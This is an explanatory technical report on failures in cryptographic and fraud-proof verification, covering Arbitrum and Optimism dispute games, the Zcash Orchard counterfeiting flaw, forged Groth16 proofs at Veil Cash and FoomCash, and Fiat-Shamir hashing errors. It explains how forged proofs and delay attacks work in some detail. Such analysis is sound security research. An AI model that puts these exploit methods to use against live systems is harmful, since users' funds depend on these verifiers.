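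*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an honest party needs to post at most about 60 transactions in a dispute on Arbitrum, while Ethereum adds about 50,000 blocks a week. To win by blocking the defender's transactions, an attacker would have to keep a few dozen of them out of almost every block for days.

L2BEAT, an organisation that monitors rollups, publishes the current rules of both networks. The figures below come from its *Arbitrum One* and *OP Mainnet*. ETH is Ethereum's currency.

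| | Arbitrum One | OP Mainnet |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit to post a claim | 3,600 ETH | 0.08 ETH |
| Deposits during a dispute | 555 ETH, then 79 ETH | about 9.5% more at each move, up to 691 ETH in all |
| Time limit | 6 days 8 hours | 3 days 12 hours on each clock, with extensions |
| Who may post and challenge claims | anyone with the deposit | anyone with the deposit |
| Who can change the rules at once | 9 of 12 council members | 10 of 13 council members together with the Optimism Foundation |

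Starting a dispute on OP Mainnet is cheap, but seeing it through to the end is expensive, since the final move alone requires a deposit of about 60 ETH. Arbitrum requires most of the money at the start.

### Delay attacks and Arbitrum's redesign

Arbitrum's original protocol guaranteed that an honest party would win every match it played, but it did not limit how long the matches would take altogether. Each party could play only one opponent at a time. An attacker with many accounts could set them against one another first, and have them lose as slowly as the clocks allowed, before the honest party got its turn. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that N deposits would let an attacker delay withdrawals by about 2N challenge periods. With one-week periods, ten deposits could have held up every withdrawal for about 20 weeks.

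Letting everyone play at once would have prevented the delay but multiplied the cost. Five honest parties facing 20 dishonest ones would have played 100 matches. Each honest party would also have needed its own deposit, since an account that backs the right answer may still belong to an attacker who plans to lose. Arbitrum chose the slower version and allowed only an approved group to take part. The group included more than ten parties with established reputations.

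BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay), the replacement, went live on Arbitrum One on 12 February 2025. Each party now commits in advance to the fingerprints of all the intermediate states as well as the final one, so it can post only one valid midpoint in each round. An accomplice can no longer back the right answer and then lose on purpose. Honest strangers can continue from one another's moves, so if one goes offline, another can finish the game. One deposit on the correct history is enough for all of them, and all the disputes run in parallel.

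This change caps the delay. According to L2BEAT's current figures, two sides that play as slowly as possible can take up to 12 days and 17 hours, and Arbitrum adds two days for its Security Council to intervene. Arbitrum no longer needs a list of approved participants to prevent endless delays.

### Running out of money

Participants in a dispute must pay transaction fees and lock up deposits. A well-funded attacker can make one false claim after another until the honest side can no longer afford to answer. Devcon's *Fraud proofs war* (2024), a summary of a conference talk by an L2BEAT researcher, describes this as the reason a single honest challenger turned out not to be enough.

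Arbitrum based its deposits on what an attack would cost each side. In October 2024 its bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion. If users could earn 5% a year on that money elsewhere, a week's delay would cost them about $3.27 million. Arbitrum recommended a deposit of more than $3.7 million and settled on 3,600 ETH, worth about $9.2 million at the time. It set the deposits at the lower levels so that an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend, even with very high Ethereum fees.

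A ratio of 1,000 to one would protect defenders far better, but Arbitrum calculated that opening a challenge would then require a deposit of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion. At the lower ratio, honest parties may still have to pool their money, and Arbitrum provides a program on Ethereum that lets strangers do this without trusting one another. L2BEAT warns that an attacker who exhausts the defenders' funds could steal money from Arbitrum One.

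Cartesi, another developer of dispute games, uses a tournament. In earlier methods, an honest party's work grows in proportion to the number of opponents. With the method in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), it grows only with the logarithm of that number, so going from a thousand fake opponents to a million roughly doubles the number of rounds.

On OP Mainnet, the winner of a match takes the loser's deposit. An attacker who controls both players gets the money back, so a sham match costs almost nothing beyond fees. But it does little to delay withdrawals, because the network's claims are independent and users can rely on a later one. L2BEAT still lists exhaustion of the defenders' funds as a risk.

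### The verifier's dilemma

Somebody must also notice that a claim is false. Checking a rollup means rerunning its transactions, which costs money every day, and the reward for catching a false claim comes only if someone posts one. If the checkers deter all cheating, they earn nothing and have a reason to stop. Once they stop, cheating becomes profitable. Blockchain economists call this the verifier's dilemma.

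The checking has to be reliable enough to make cheating unprofitable. Let G be the amount a cheat could steal, D the deposit at stake and q the probability that somebody notices the false claim and wins the dispute. The cheat gains G with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so cheating is unprofitable on average only when q is greater than G/(G + D). With $3.4 billion in Arbitrum's bridge and a $9.2 million deposit, q must exceed 99.7%. Because the deposit is so small compared with the amount a cheat could steal, deterrence depends almost entirely on near-certain detection.

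The checker's incentives work against this. If a check costs c and catching a cheat is worth R, checking pays only when the probability of a false claim is above c/R. At $10 a check and a reward of $100,000, more than one claim in 10,000 would have to be false. In an honest network, that many claims would never be false. When there are several checkers, each can also leave the work to the others because, as *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) puts it, "it is cheaper still to assume that somebody else has done the verification".

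Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, reached a similar result with a formal model in which the players' incentives do not lead them to behave as the designers expect. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) examines what happens when validators are not paid for checking. According to Arbitrum's account of the paper, the only stable outcome is one in which the parties choose their actions partly at random. Some claims are then false and some go unchecked, so a false claim can be accepted.

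These models leave out people who check claims for reasons of their own. Anyone with money on Arbitrum could lose it if a false claim succeeds. Arbitrum's node software also checks claims by default, so anyone who already runs a node incurs little extra expense. Exchanges and lenders benefit from knowing whether a withdrawal is genuine. But such checking is hard to measure, because a validator that never objects looks the same from outside whether it has checked every claim or none. *Looking for Attention* (2025) therefore proposes testing validators at random.

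Truebit's remedy, as described in *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022), was to force participants to post a wrong result from time to time so that checkers would have something to find. The same paper credits Arbitrum with "attention challenges", which penalise validators who cannot show that they have done the computation. Arbitrum's own documentation mentions such challenges only as a possible addition to future versions of BoLD, and confirms that the protocol itself pays nobody for checking.

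### Optimism's launch and suspension

On 10 June 2024, Optimism opened its dispute game on OP Mainnet to everyone. Optimism's *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024) announced that users could now withdraw money without a trusted third party and that anyone could challenge an invalid withdrawal. Two months later, the Optimism Foundation closed the game to the public, as The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024) reported. Only one trusted party could then post claims.

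The reason was a set of audits by three security groups, Spearbit, Cantina and Code4rena. Mofi set out the results in *Upgrade Proposal #10* on behalf of OP Labs, the company that develops Optimism's software. The proposal fixed 12 of the auditors' findings. OP Labs rated two of them as high severity, three as medium and seven as low. Nobody had exploited any of them, and OP Labs said its monitoring would have detected an attempt.

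One of the two serious flaws was that the simulated processor, which the game uses to run a disputed program, did not check certain memory addresses properly. This could in principle have let an attacker change the program while it ran. OP Labs thought such an attack was infeasible but fixed the flaw because of the possible damage. The other flaw was that the processor received the wrong block number, so a false challenge could defeat a true claim. This was a failure of completeness, because an honest party could follow the rules and still lose.

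One of the three medium flaws could replace correct data with an error message, so that the wrong side won. Another allowed an attacker to skip a waiting period and insert invalid data. The third did not affect the result of the game, but it could make honest challengers, on whom the system relies, lose their deposits.

The auditors found these flaws after the launch because OP Labs' policy did not require an audit of the dispute game before launch. OP Labs had paid for an audit of the fallback, the mechanism that lets the Foundation suspend the game, and reasoned that the fallback could undo any wrong result from the game. In the discussion of the proposal, one Optimism delegate objected that outside auditors had not reviewed the fixes either. Another commenter argued that if bugs are common and the system often has to fall back, its safety depends mostly on the honesty of its council.

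The suspension cancelled all pending withdrawals. Users had to submit them again and could wait up to 13 days in total instead of the usual seven. The upgrade that fixed the flaws took effect on 11 September 2024, according to Base's *Granite*, and the game has since reopened to everyone.

### Faults in the referee

All the serious flaws in Optimism's game would have mattered even if the challenger had been honest, attentive and well funded. The theory of refereed delegation assumes that the referee executes the last step correctly. On a blockchain, the referee is a program that has to reproduce a processor's behaviour exactly, including its rarest instructions.

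Arbitrum has had similar problems. Monica and Iglesias (2026), working for the security firm Trail of Bits, reviewed a new version of its contracts in *Offchain Labs Arbitrum Nitro External DA Security Assessment*. They found that the program that verifies the single disputed step lacked some of the checks in the software it is supposed to replicate, so the two programs could give different answers.

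In October 2026, Arbitrum's Security Council put a safeguard called the OspSoundnessGuard into effect. If someone shows that two contradictory results for the same step both pass the referee's check, the guard can pause the whole rollup. L2BEAT describes it as a circuit breaker that anyone can trigger. It works only when the referee accepts both results, so it would not catch a referee that accepted the false result and rejected the true one.

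Other chains have a dispute game that does not work. L2BEAT lists one, built with Optimism's software, whose game crashes whenever it runs because the developers left the chain's ID out of a configuration file. It found another on which no dispute could end correctly. Both chains depend entirely on a few approved operators. On a third chain, L2BEAT notes, only the party that posts the claims can submit a fraud proof, so the honest-challenger assumption amounts to trusting the prover to report its own false claims.

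### How often disputes happen

Real disputes seem to be rare, though nobody publishes a reliable count. L2BEAT records 76 upgrades to Arbitrum One's contracts and 132 to OP Mainnet's but doesn't count disputes for either. Some games have taken place, since Arbitrum has a visualisation that replays real on-chain halvings. But Alvarez and colleagues describe a run with no challenge as typical, and in their design such a run leaves no confiscated deposits to pay the honest parties.

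Arbitrum One produces one claim an hour, or nearly 9,000 a year. A long series of uncontested claims could arise because the deposits deter cheating, because the validators would be honest anyway, or because nobody checked and nobody happened to cheat. For most of its history, Arbitrum also admitted only approved validators, so its early record provides little evidence about how the game works when anyone can enter.

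The record also doesn't show how likely an honest challenger is to win, since only contested claims can show that. Audits provide better evidence. In 2024 they found flaws in a live game that had not surfaced in two months of operation. A network could also learn more by running disputes on purpose, as Truebit's forced errors were meant to do.

Faulty software and configuration, or rules that shut challengers out, caused the documented failures. None happened because everyone had overlooked a false claim. This is only weak evidence that the honest-challenger assumption is safe, because hardly anyone has tested it with real money at stake.

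### Security councils

Both networks have people who can overrule the dispute game. Any nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council, acting together, can change any of the network's main contracts without a vote or a waiting period. OP Mainnet's own Security Council and the Optimism Foundation must act together to change its contracts, but the Foundation can stop withdrawals on its own.

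The councils have used their powers for a range of problems. In October 2025, Arbitrum's council repaired a flaw in Stylus, a part of the network that runs programs written in ordinary programming languages. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) reports that the council finished the upgrade about two hours after the Foundation's call. In May 2026, the council fixed a weakness in a contract that controls upgrades, and the Foundation said no money had been at risk.

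The Arbitrum Security Council's most drastic intervention was a response to a theft, not to a software fault in Arbitrum. In April 2026, someone who had exploited KelpDAO, a separate financial project, held about 30,766 ETH on Arbitrum One. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced a contract on Ethereum, used the replacement to move the ETH out of the thief's reach, and restored the original contract, all in one transaction. The council could move any other user's money the same way, so users must trust its members as well as the dispute game.

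L2BEAT puts both networks at "Stage 1", which requires that users be able to withdraw their money even if the operators are malicious and the council has disappeared. At Stage 2, the council may act only on bugs that someone can prove on the blockchain, and users must have at least 30 days to leave before any other upgrade. Neither network has reached Stage 2, more than a year after BoLD opened Arbitrum One to everyone.

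### From disputes to SNARKs

Neither network had replaced its dispute game with SNARKs by the autumn of 2026. L2BEAT still lists both under interactive fraud proofs. An upgrade to OP Mainnet on 24 September 2026 changed the program its games run and the form of the claims, but kept the deposits, the clocks and the game's 73 levels.

Some other rollups, including Starknet and ZKsync Era, have long required a proof with every batch of transactions. L2BEAT also lists a chain built with Optimism's software that uses Kailua, a hybrid system in which a zero-knowledge proof settles a dispute without a long series of moves. L2BEAT still classes such systems as optimistic because they can accept a claim without a proof when nobody objects. The proof shortens the dispute and cuts the cost of defending a true claim, but somebody still has to notice false claims.

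A rollup that requires a proof for every batch has no verifier's dilemma and needs no challenge period. Its safety depends on the proof system and on the program that checks the proofs. If that program accepts a false proof, the false result takes effect with no chance for an honest challenger to object.

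## Zcash, Veil Cash and FoomCash: deployed verifiers that accepted false proofs

Zcash is a blockchain that hides who pays whom and how much. Users keep their money in "shielded pools", and every payment inside a pool comes with a SNARK showing that the payer owns the coins and has not already spent them. Nobody else can see the coins, so the network can check a payment only by checking its proof. From May 2022 until June 2026, the verifier for Orchard, Zcash's main pool, would have accepted certain false proofs. In February and March 2026, the verifiers of two much smaller projects, Veil Cash and FoomCash, accepted forged proofs.

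### Under-constrained circuits

A circuit is under-constrained if its equations allow values that the original program could never produce. Suppose a developer wants a circuit to prove that y = x³, where everyone can see x and y. The program copies x into a, squares a to get s, and multiplies s by a to get y. The circuit therefore needs three equations: a − x = 0, s − a·a = 0 and y − s·a = 0.

Suppose the developer writes the code that copies x into a but forgets the equation a − x = 0. For x = 2, an honest prover's software still sets a = 2, s = 4 and y = 8, and the verifier accepts. But a dishonest prover can set a = 3 and s = 9 and claim that 2³ = 27. The verifier accepts this too, because both remaining equations hold. With the missing equation, the verifier would reject the false claim because a − x would be 1.

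More random questions would not help, because they test only whether the prover has values that satisfy the equations. Here the prover has such values even though the claim is false. Only a person or program that compares the equations with the intended claim can find the error.

### The missing constraint in Orchard

The flaw in Orchard was of this kind. Its circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, using a loop that needs the same point at every step. According to the security advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the constraints forced the loop's copies of the point to equal one another, but not to equal the point used in the rest of the circuit. A prover could therefore put a different point into the loop and still satisfy the constraints.

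Orchard relied on this multiplication to confirm that a payer had used the right keys for a coin. To spend a coin, the payer publishes a serial number derived from those keys, and the network rejects any number it has seen before. Without the check on the keys, one coin could have many valid-looking serial numbers, so its owner could have spent it repeatedly. The flaw also allowed a form of theft, because someone who had learned the private details of another user's coin could have spent it without the key that authorises spending.

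Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, disclosed the flaw in June 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) wrote in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit ZEC, Zcash's currency, inside Orchard. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, unlimited inflation of the total supply was impossible. Both statements are right, because Zcash publicly counts the coins that enter and leave each pool and never lets more leave than came in, a rule developers call the turnstile. An attacker could still have withdrawn fake coins from Orchard in place of real ones, and whoever tried to withdraw last would have borne the loss.

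### How Hornby found it

In April 2026, Shielded Labs hired Taylor Hornby, a security engineer who knew Zcash well, to look for flaws before attackers did. Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 for a targeted review of the Orchard circuit and found the missing constraint on 29 May, the day after Anthropic released the model. With the model's help, he wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a private test network, where it produced counterfeit coins.

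The speed is striking because, according to Wilcox and colleagues, the flaw had escaped many of the world's best cryptographers for years. But Hornby had been studying the protocol with AI tools for weeks, had built his own software and prompts to direct the model, and chose which circuit to examine, so we can't tell from this one discovery how much the model contributed.

The security firm zkSecurity (2026) audited the repaired code for a week in June, and its report helps explain why the reviewers missed the flaw. In Halo2, the software library behind Orchard, a developer can pass a value to a component that uses it only to compute the prover's numbers. The value becomes part of the constraint system only if the component also adds an equation for it. An honest prover's numbers always match the value, so ordinary tests pass even if the equation is missing. A test would reveal the gap only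 if it simulated a prover that cheats on that value.

The code also looked almost right. Halo2 has one instruction that assigns a value and another that assigns it and requires it to equal an existing value. The developers had used the first where they needed the second, and the fix was to replace it. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes a similar mistake from 2019 in circomlib, a widely used library of circuits. A developer had typed "=", which only assigns a value, instead of "<==", which also constrains it. The mistake could have let someone empty Tornado Cash, a private payment service on Ethereum.

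zkSecurity suspects that developers worry about the complicated parts of a system and overlook simple mistakes elsewhere. That is an impression from its audits of other projects, but Orchard fits it. The faulty loop used shortcut formulas for adding points, which give wrong answers in rare cases, and the designers had good reasons to believe that those cases could not arise. The shortcut was safe, and the mistake was in copying a value into the loop.

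### The emergency repair

Hornby reported the flaw just before midnight on 29 May to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), one of the groups that develop Zcash. Publishing a corrected circuit immediately would have shown attackers where to look while they could still exploit the flaw, so ZODL began with an upgrade that blocked all Orchard transactions. ZODL's founder, Josh Swihart, said this stopped any exploit without revealing the full problem, according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*. A later upgrade added the corrected circuit and reopened the pool.

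The network blocked Orchard on 2 June UTC and reopened it on 3 June UTC. Published dates for the fix range from 1 to 3 June, mostly because of time zones. The GitHub Advisory Database puts the blocking upgrade at about 21:30 on 1 June in US Mountain Time. The corrected circuit took effect at 00:05 on 3 June in US Eastern Time, still 2 June in Mountain Time. The use of Mountain Time would explain why Wilcox and colleagues date the fix to 1 June in one place and the end of the emergency response to 2 June in another.

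Sources disagree on the hour of the first upgrade. Live Bitcoin News reports that it activated at about 02:00 UTC, an hour and a half earlier than the advisory's time, after an initial attempt ran into difficulties. Either way, Orchard was closed for about a day.

The disclosure on 4 June drove down the price of ZEC, even though nobody had found a counterfeit coin. The price fell 31% in 24 hours, much of that in the five hours after the announcement, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (2026).

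### What the supply check can show

Orchard's zero-knowledge proofs kept transactions private as designed, so the blockchain holds no record that could show whether an earlier attack took place. The serial numbers from a repeated spend look exactly like those from an honest one, and the proof reveals nothing about the values the prover chose.

Wilcox and colleagues argued that an attack was unlikely because few people had the skill and opportunity to find the flaw, Hornby had used the latest tools to find it first, and the developers had closed it within days. These arguments concern how hard the flaw was to find and are not direct evidence of what happened during the four years it was open. Wilcox and colleagues told users not to rely on their assessment and proposed a new pool that would let everyone check the supply of coins.

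That pool, Ironwood, opened on 28 July 2026. It uses the corrected circuit with minor changes, while Orchard now allows only withdrawals. The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026) reported that users had moved 40,207 ZEC to Ironwood on the first day, leaving about 3.6 million in Orchard. The investment firm Galaxy reported that they had moved about 410,000 ZEC by 30 July, roughly 11% of the total in the two pools.

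The check gives immediate assurance about the total supply. Before the launch, Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox, said users would be able to verify on the first day that no more than 16 million ZEC were in circulation (MetaTrader, *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*). This would be true even if someone had counterfeited coins, because the turnstile would stop any excess from leaving Orchard. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* also explains that the cap does not depend on how many users have moved their money.

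It is harder to establish whether anyone used the flaw. Suppose Orchard's public balance is M coins, owners will never withdraw L of the real coins, and an attacker made F fake ones. If all the other real coins and all the fake ones are withdrawn, the attempted withdrawals total M − L + F. The turnstile blocks a withdrawal only when that total exceeds M, so it reveals the attack only if F is greater than L. For example, if owners have lost the keys to 100,000 coins, an attacker could withdraw up to 100,000 fake ones without the turnstile blocking any withdrawal.

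ZODL expects that some coins will never move, because people have lost wallets or thrown away recovery phrases. An excess would also appear only near the end of the migration, when the public balance had almost run out. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* states that there is no evidence of an exploit, but with about 89% of the balance still in Orchard at the end of July, the migration would have looked the same with or without one. The migration also cannot reveal theft of existing coins, since theft does not change their number.

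### The earlier Zcash flaw

Zcash had an earlier, similar flaw that allowed counterfeiting. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that then developed Zcash, found it in March 2018. The company kept the flaw secret, removed it with an upgrade in October 2018, and disclosed it in February 2019. The repair took almost eight months, compared with less than five days for Orchard.

The error was in the cryptography. A 2014 paper's procedure for generating the proof system's public parameters produced extra values that a dishonest prover could use to get around a check. A programmer who followed the paper exactly would have reproduced the flaw, and reviewing the circuit's equations would not have revealed it. In Orchard, by contrast, the published proof system was sound but the circuit was missing a constraint.

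In both cases, privacy prevented anyone from finding out whether an attacker had used the flaw. zkSecurity notes that this is still unknown for the earlier flaw, which affected the Sprout pool. Sprout also has a turnstile, and ZODL mentions that the pool still contains funds years after newer pools replaced it. Orchard's migration may well end the same way, with the supply protected but no one knowing whether an attacker used the flaw.

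### Veil Cash and FoomCash: a skipped setup step

Veil Cash and FoomCash used Groth16, a SNARK with very short proofs. Groth16 requires a trusted setup before use, in which developers generate public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroy the secrets, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Usually several people contribute randomness in turn, and the result is secure if at least one of them destroys their secret.

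The setup has two phases. Many circuits can share the parameters from the first phase, but each circuit needs its own second phase. A popular tool called snarkjs starts the second phase by setting two parameters to the same placeholder value, although they must end up independent. The first contribution of randomness changes one of them. zkSecurity found that nobody had made that contribution at either project, so the two parameters were still equal when the verifiers went live. Anyone could then forge a proof of any claim without knowing a secret.

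Like a missing constraint, the mistake was hard to notice in ordinary use, because a verifier with the placeholder still accepts honest proofs. FoomCash, a lottery on Ethereum and a related network called Base, had offered a bounty of about $500,000 since June 2025 to anyone who could break it, and about eight months passed before someone did.

The first attack was on Veil Cash, a privacy pool on Base that its developers had adapted from Tornado Cash. Users deposited 0.1 ETH at a time, and an attacker emptied the pool with 29 false withdrawals in a single transaction. zkSecurity gives the loss as 5 ETH in its summary but 2.9 ETH, or about $5,000, in its detailed account. The lower figure must be right, since it equals 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ETH. The 5 in the summary may be the loss in thousands of dollars, mislabeled as ETH.

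Days later, a member of zkSecurity's team recognised the same mistake in FoomCash and withdrew 99.97% of its tokens on Base to keep them from thieves. Another friendly hacker independently withdrew 99.99% of the tokens on Ethereum. zkSecurity gives two values for the rescue, about $1.5 million and $1.4 million, a small difference for a thinly traded token. Some websites reported the rescue as an attack, according to zkSecurity. A total of losses from forged proofs should therefore include about $5,000 for Veil Cash but not the rescued FoomCash money.

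People noticed these cases quickly because the forged proofs released money from contracts whose balances everyone can see. Someone who forged proofs in Orchard could have kept or spent the fake coins inside the pool without changing any public balance.

zkSecurity admits that the same thing could have happened to a project it had audited, since clients often do not ask auditors to examine how they deploy a system. After the two incidents, the security company Dedaub searched many blockchains for verifiers with the same fault. It found a few, but none with significant funds or recent activity.

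### What 141 vulnerabilities have in common

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of such flaws, covers 2018 to 2024. It classifies 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems by where they arose and which property they broke. The "proof system" row below covers the software that generates and checks proofs, and "application" covers the code around it.

| Where the flaw arose | Total | Broke soundness | Broke completeness | Leaked secrets |
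|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 | 5 | 0 |
| Proof system | 23 | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Application | 13 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Compiler | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| All | 141 | 124 | 14 | 3 |

About 88% of the flaws could have let a verifier accept a false claim, and 70% were in the circuit. Of the 99 circuit flaws, 95 left the circuit under-constrained. In 34 cases, the developers mistranslated the program's logic into equations, and in 25 they failed to restrict the inputs. In another 14, as in Orchard, the code assigned a value but never constrained it.

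Soundness flaws probably dominate partly because ordinary use exposes completeness flaws but not soundness flaws. The survey also took only critical and high-impact findings from audits, which adds to the imbalance.

Of the 141 flaws, 101 came from audits, 24 from developers' bug trackers and 16 from separate public disclosures. Chaliasos and colleagues examined 107 audit reports, and 75 of them (70%) described at least one flaw specific to SNARKs. That percentage is not the probability that a deployed system is unsafe, because developers can fix what an audit finds, many of the reports had no working demonstration of an attack, and the count excludes flaws that nobody has found.

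The survey also left out mistakes in the setup ceremony, so it would not have counted the fault at Veil Cash and FoomCash. It reported no known malicious attacks on SNARK systems as of 2024. According to zkSecurity, the first two known exploits, including the FoomCash rescue, both came from a mistake in the setup, although researchers had spent years worrying about subtle errors in circuits.

Some rollups in the survey accept proofs only from provers they have approved, much as Arbitrum used to keep a list of approved validators. This keeps strangers from exploiting a soundness flaw, but users then have to trust the approved provers, and the reason for requiring proofs was to avoid that kind of trust.

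### Whether the deployed check matches the proved one

Orchard, Veil Cash and FoomCash relied on the false assumption that the check running on the network was the one cryptographers had proved sound. Halo2's proofs showed that a payer had values satisfying Orchard's equations, but those equations did not fully express the rules for spending a coin. Veil Cash and FoomCash used Groth16, whose security theorem requires random, independent parameters, but two of their parameters were identical.

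Since the Orchard flaw, Zcash's developers have been trying to prove mathematically that the circuit does what it should. During its June audit, zkSecurity described the entire Orchard circuit in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved the circuit sound and complete relative to a specification. The proof has no gaps and needs only one extra assumption, which concerns the size of the elliptic curve and is harmless. According to The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026), developers said AI had reduced such work from years to weeks.

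The proof is about the Lean version of the circuit, which zkSecurity translated by hand from the deployed code with help from AI. No program checked that the two versions matched, and the firm acknowledges that it could have verified a different circuit from the one Orchard uses. People had also not reviewed all the specifications for the smaller components. zkSecurity still thinks its process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the circuit as a whole.

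One of the audit's findings shows how a correct proof can miss a real flaw. A hashing component in the Halo2 library is unsound when its input is empty. The language models that translated it into Lean required a non-empty input, and the soundness proof then succeeded. Orchard never hashes an empty input, so this flaw did not put its users at risk, but another project could have relied on the proof and hashed an empty input. zkSecurity's AI scanner flagged this flaw, as well as a component that other developers could easily misuse. The audit found nothing that endangered the repaired version of Orchard.

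Axiom, which uses AI agents to write Lean proofs about proof-system code, makes the same distinction. A computer can check the finished proof without an expert's help, but people still have to review the specification and the step that extracts a mathematical description from the code. The Block reported that when Ironwood opened, the Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe said its verification had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs". His claim holds only if the verified description matches the running software. In June, zkSecurity was still working on a way to check that match automatically.

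Veil Cash's developers made their mistake after compiling the circuit, so an exact match between circuit and code would not have prevented it. zkSecurity now insists on reviewing clients' deployment scripts as well as their circuits.

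## Replacing the live verifier with a hash function

A SNARK's verifier needs correct equations, sound setup parameters, and questions that the prover cannot predict. On a blockchain nobody is present to ask the questions, so nearly every deployed system computes them with a hash function, a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. Programmers have often left required data out of the hash, which lets a prover see the question before it settles its claim. In 2025, three researchers showed that a standard proof system can accept false claims even when the hash covers everything it should.

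### Why deployed systems stopped asking questions

Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares the problem to a student who has to convince a full auditorium that 100 homework answers are right. A professor can draw ten numbers from a hat and grade those answers, but the audience may suspect that the student bribed the professor to rig the draw. Each spectator could question the student separately, but on a blockchain some spectators check the record long afterwards.

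Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov note in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* that live questioning is often impractical on a blockchain, because it takes several rounds of communication and a source of randomness that nobody can bias. Live questioning is easier for a verifier that deals with a single prover, and some protocols for AI systems retain it by rewinding the prover.

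### From three messages to one

Many interactive proofs consist of three messages. The prover sends a commitment, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover responds. In Schnorr's protocol, one of the simplest, the prover shows that it knows a secret number x without revealing it. Everyone knows a number g and the value h = gˣ, with all powers taken modulo a prime. If the prime is large, computing x from h is infeasible.

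For a small example, let the prime be 23 and let g be 2, whose powers modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps. If the secret is x = 7, then h is the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23, which is 13.

1. The prover picks a random r, say 4, and sends u = 2⁴ = 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c from 0 to 10, say 3.
3. The prover sends z = r + cx = 4 + 21 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.

The verifier accepts if gᶻ = u × hᶜ modulo 23. The left side is 2³ = 8. The right side is 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23.

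A prover that could answer two different challenges after sending 16 could work out the secret from the two answers. The answer for c = 5 is 6, which is 3 more than the answer for c = 3. Because the challenges differ by 2, doubling the secret must give 3 modulo 11, and 7 is the only number that does. A prover that doesn't know the secret can therefore be ready for at most one of the 11 challenges. Real systems have so many possible challenges that its chance of guessing the right one is about one in 2¹²⁸.

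This reasoning assumes that the prover sent u before it learned c. Someone who learns the challenge first can choose a commitment to fit it without knowing the secret, which is why a recording of a live exchange doesn't convince anyone except the verifier who took part.

The Fiat–Shamir transform forces the prover to choose u before learning c, without a live verifier. The prover computes c as the hash of g, the prime, h and u, and then publishes u and z. Anyone can recompute c and make the same check. A cheating prover who changes u after seeing c gets a different challenge. In longer protocols, each challenge is the hash of the claim and every message so far.

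### What the random oracle model assumes

In 1996, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved the transform secure in the random oracle model. The model treats the hash function as an oracle that gives an independent random answer to each new input and repeats that answer whenever the input recurs. *How to prove false statements?* (Green, 2025) describes this oracle as a random lookup table far too large for anyone to know. A real hash function such as SHA-3 is a short public program, so the theorem no longer applies once developers substitute it for the oracle. They rely instead on experience that such systems have mostly remained secure when the hash function is good. The cryptographer Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine that it is hard to find a cryptographic application whose security analysis doesn't use this approach.

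Even with a perfect random oracle, the transform gives a cheating prover unlimited attempts in private. The prover can discard an unfavorable challenge, change its commitment and hash again. Green considers a protocol with 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges, exactly one of which lets a cheating prover succeed. Against a live verifier, the prover succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. With the hash function, a prover that can compute 2⁵⁰ hashes raises that probability to 2⁻²⁰⁶, which is still negligible.

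Private attempts matter far more when the soundness error is larger. Twenty trials of Freivalds' matrix check miss an error at most about once in a million, which is ample against a live verifier, who would notice a string of failures. If a hash supplies the coin tosses, a prover can keep altering its false product until one version passes, which may take only about a million tries. This helps explain why cryptographers demand error probabilities near 2⁻¹²⁸. Protocols with many rounds also need a stronger, round-by-round form of soundness, because a cheating prover can retry each round separately. A debater that trains against a copy of its judge has a similar advantage, because it can test many versions of a false argument and present only one that wins.

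### Hashes that left out part of the claim

According to Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022), the transform is safe only if the hash covers every public value in the claim and every public value the prover computes along the way. Suppose a programmer hashes u in Schnorr's protocol but forgets h. The challenge then no longer depends on the claim, so a cheating prover can choose h after the challenge is fixed and get the verifier to accept a proof without knowing h's secret exponent. Cryptographers call the version that doesn't hash the whole claim the weak Fiat–Shamir transform, and the version that does the strong one.

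Trail of Bits found the weak version, or something close to it, in seven software libraries, including ones from ING Bank and the Ethereum company ConsenSys. It named the flaw Frozen Heart, from "forging of zero knowledge proofs". It notified the developers on 18 March 2022 and published its findings on 13 April. By then four developers had patched their code and ING had deleted its library. Trail of Bits could not reach the other two.

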